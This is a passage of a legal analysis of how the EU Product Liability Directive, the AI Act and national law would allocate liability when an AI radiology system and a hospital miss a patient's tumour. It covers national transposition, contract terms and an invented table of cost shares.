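The logs may no longer exist, because the hospital only has to keep them for six months and the patient learned about the tumour after eleven. Her medical records should still exist, but they may not show what the software displayed or how long the radiologist looked at the scan. The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if she sues only the company, national law determines whether the hospital has to hand over its records.

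### Which countries have adopted the new rules

Member states must bring the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had prepared draft laws, and seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

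Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, as Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

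The delays matter because a person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. In a country without the new law, the patient would depend on the old product liability rules, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might also be able to sue the state for the delay. But most countries should have adopted the new law by 2029.

National laws will still differ somewhat. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a less demanding test for easing the burden of proof on grounds of technical complexity. The Directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

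### A claim against the hospital

The hospital is not liable under the Directive merely because it used a defective product. It would count as the manufacturer if it had built the system for its own use or sold it under its own name. It would also count as the manufacturer if it had substantially modified the system without the company's involvement, for example by retraining it to look for a different disease.

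In this example, the hospital did none of these things, so the patient needs a claim under national law, which Article 2(4)(b) of the Directive leaves intact. The details vary by country, but she typically has to show that the radiologist or the hospital fell below the expected standard of care. If any competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, the AI's wrong answer is unlikely to excuse the miss.

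Suppose instead that the tumour was hard to see and the hospital had never trained its radiologists to use the system. The lack of training probably breaches Article 26(2) of the AI Act, and a national court could treat the breach as evidence that the hospital was careless.

In Germany, the patient might be able to base a claim on the hospital's breach of Article 26 itself. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law that is intended to protect others. The patient would argue that Article 26 protects people's health. The hospital would reply that the legislators left enforcement to public authorities and gave individuals no right to damages. The patient's argument seems slightly better, because the oversight that Article 26 requires is expressly meant to protect health, but a court could decide either way.

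She would also have to show that training would have made a difference. Section 630h(4) of the same code presumes causation when the person treating a patient was not qualified for the treatment. That presumption may not help her, because a radiologist who missed a half-day software course is still qualified.

Even a hospital that complies fully with Article 26 can be liable for a careless reading.

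### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have allowed courts to order the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Courts would also have presumed a causal link in some cases, including some where a user had not followed the instructions. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer sees no successor.

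The patient therefore has EU rules on evidence to help her against the software company, but only national rules against the hospital. This gives her a reason to sue the company even if the hospital was mostly at fault.

However, the withdrawn proposal might not have helped her. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a person's decision when the AI had only provided advice, and the hospital would have pointed out that its radiologist made the final decision. The Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced to the person and was no harder to prove than in a case without AI. This reasoning is questionable, because it can be very difficult to prove why a radiologist accepted a wrong result. The proposal would have been more useful if the system had filed the scan as clear without showing it to anyone.

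Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring back the AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act does not compensate anyone, so it cannot replace a liability law. A stronger argument against new rules is that product liability and national law already cover many injuries, though patients would still face the gap in evidence when suing hospitals.

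### Who pays the €300,000

The Directive makes manufacturers of products and components jointly liable for the same damage. The patient can demand the full amount from any one of them, though she cannot collect it twice. Whether the hospital is jointly liable with them depends on national law. We assume here that it is, and that national law divides the final cost according to how much each organisation contributed to the injury. The shares in the table are invented.

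| What went wrong | Provider's final cost | Hospital's final cost | Supplier's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable override | €240,000 | €60,000 | – |
| Good override, untrained staff | €0 | €300,000 | – |
| Confusing override, untrained staff | €100,000 | €200,000 | – |
| Faulty component | €0 | €0 | €300,000 |
| Faulty component, but the provider gave up its right to recover the money | €300,000 | €0 | €0 |

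Suppose the radiologist notices a faint shadow but cannot override the software, which has already closed the scan as clear and lets only an administrator reopen it. The radiologist gives up. The patient claims €300,000 from the provider, and Article 13(1) of the Directive prevents the provider from reducing this amount by blaming the hospital. After paying, the provider can seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. A court might hold the hospital responsible for a fifth of the loss, because the radiologist could have phoned the administrator or ordered another scan.

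If the radiologist had never doubted the AI, a working override would have made no difference, so its absence would not have caused the injury. The patient would then have to rely on another defect, such as the missing warning for blurred scans.

**Untrained staff.** The system puts an orange border around blurred scans and has a working override. The hospital skipped the short course that the instructions require, and the radiologist mistook the border for a display setting. If tests showed that trained radiologists understood the border and used the override well, the system is probably not defective and the hospital bears the whole loss.

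The provider's position is weaker if it knew that hospitals often skip the course and that the border confuses people who have not taken it. The provider could easily have used words instead of a colour. If a court finds both organisations liable, the provider may have to pay the patient €300,000 and then recover €200,000 from the hospital, with the risk that the hospital cannot pay.

**A faulty component.** The provider bought an image-cleaning module from another company. After an update, the module misclassifies small tumours as noise and deletes them before the scan reaches the AI or the radiologist. The radiologist sees nothing wrong, so has no reason to override the AI. The patient can claim compensation from the provider or the supplier. The provider cannot defend itself by saying that the fault appeared after the sale, because it authorised the update. If the provider pays, it can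 recover the money from the supplier under Article 14 of the Directive and national law.

The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the provider's design or instructions, such as an order to remove every spot smaller than six millimetres. The provider cannot recover anything from it if the supplier was a small company when it put the module on the market and the provider had agreed in the contract not to seek repayment. If the module was free open-source software that its developers supplied outside any commercial activity, the provider is liable to the patient but the developers are not.

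### What a contract can shift

Under Article 15 of the Directive, no contract between the provider and the hospital can reduce what the provider owes the patient. National law also may not cap her compensation from the provider. The contract also cannot transfer the provider's duty under the AI Act to design for oversight, or the hospital's duty to assign competent people.

The contract between the hospital and the provider can change who finally bears the loss, within the limits of national contract law. Suppose the hospital pays the patient in the case with no usable override, but the contract caps the provider's liability to the hospital at one year's licence fee of €40,000. The hospital would recover €40,000 instead of €240,000. It might try to avoid the cap by taking over the patient's claim against the provider, which Article 5(2) allows if the law or a contract provides for it. It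 is unclear whether this would work, because Article 15 protects the injured person and the cap binds the hospital.

A provider might also ask the hospital to reimburse it for every claim over a missed diagnosis. The provider would then have less financial reason to build a warning for blurred scans, which the hospital cannot build itself. It would be better to follow the division in Article 14(3), so that the provider pays when a built-in measure fails and the hospital pays when it has not carried out its own measures. Both would need evidence of what happened, so they should agree to keep the relevant logs for much longer than six months, as far as data protection law allows. Reed Smith similarly advises companies to check that their contracts give them access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

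A hospital cannot easily tell before buying a system whether people can effectively oversee it. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, thinks a contract could also make the provider's assurance more credible by having the provider promise to pay a large sum if oversight fails. But courts in some countries refuse to enforce agreed sums far above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human capability as a reason to enforce such a sum.

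Such a promise also protects the hospital only as far as the provider can pay. Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions may not affect a tumour detector, but they could affect a system that also drafts the radiologist's report. The hospital should therefore read the provider's insurance policy before relying on the contract.
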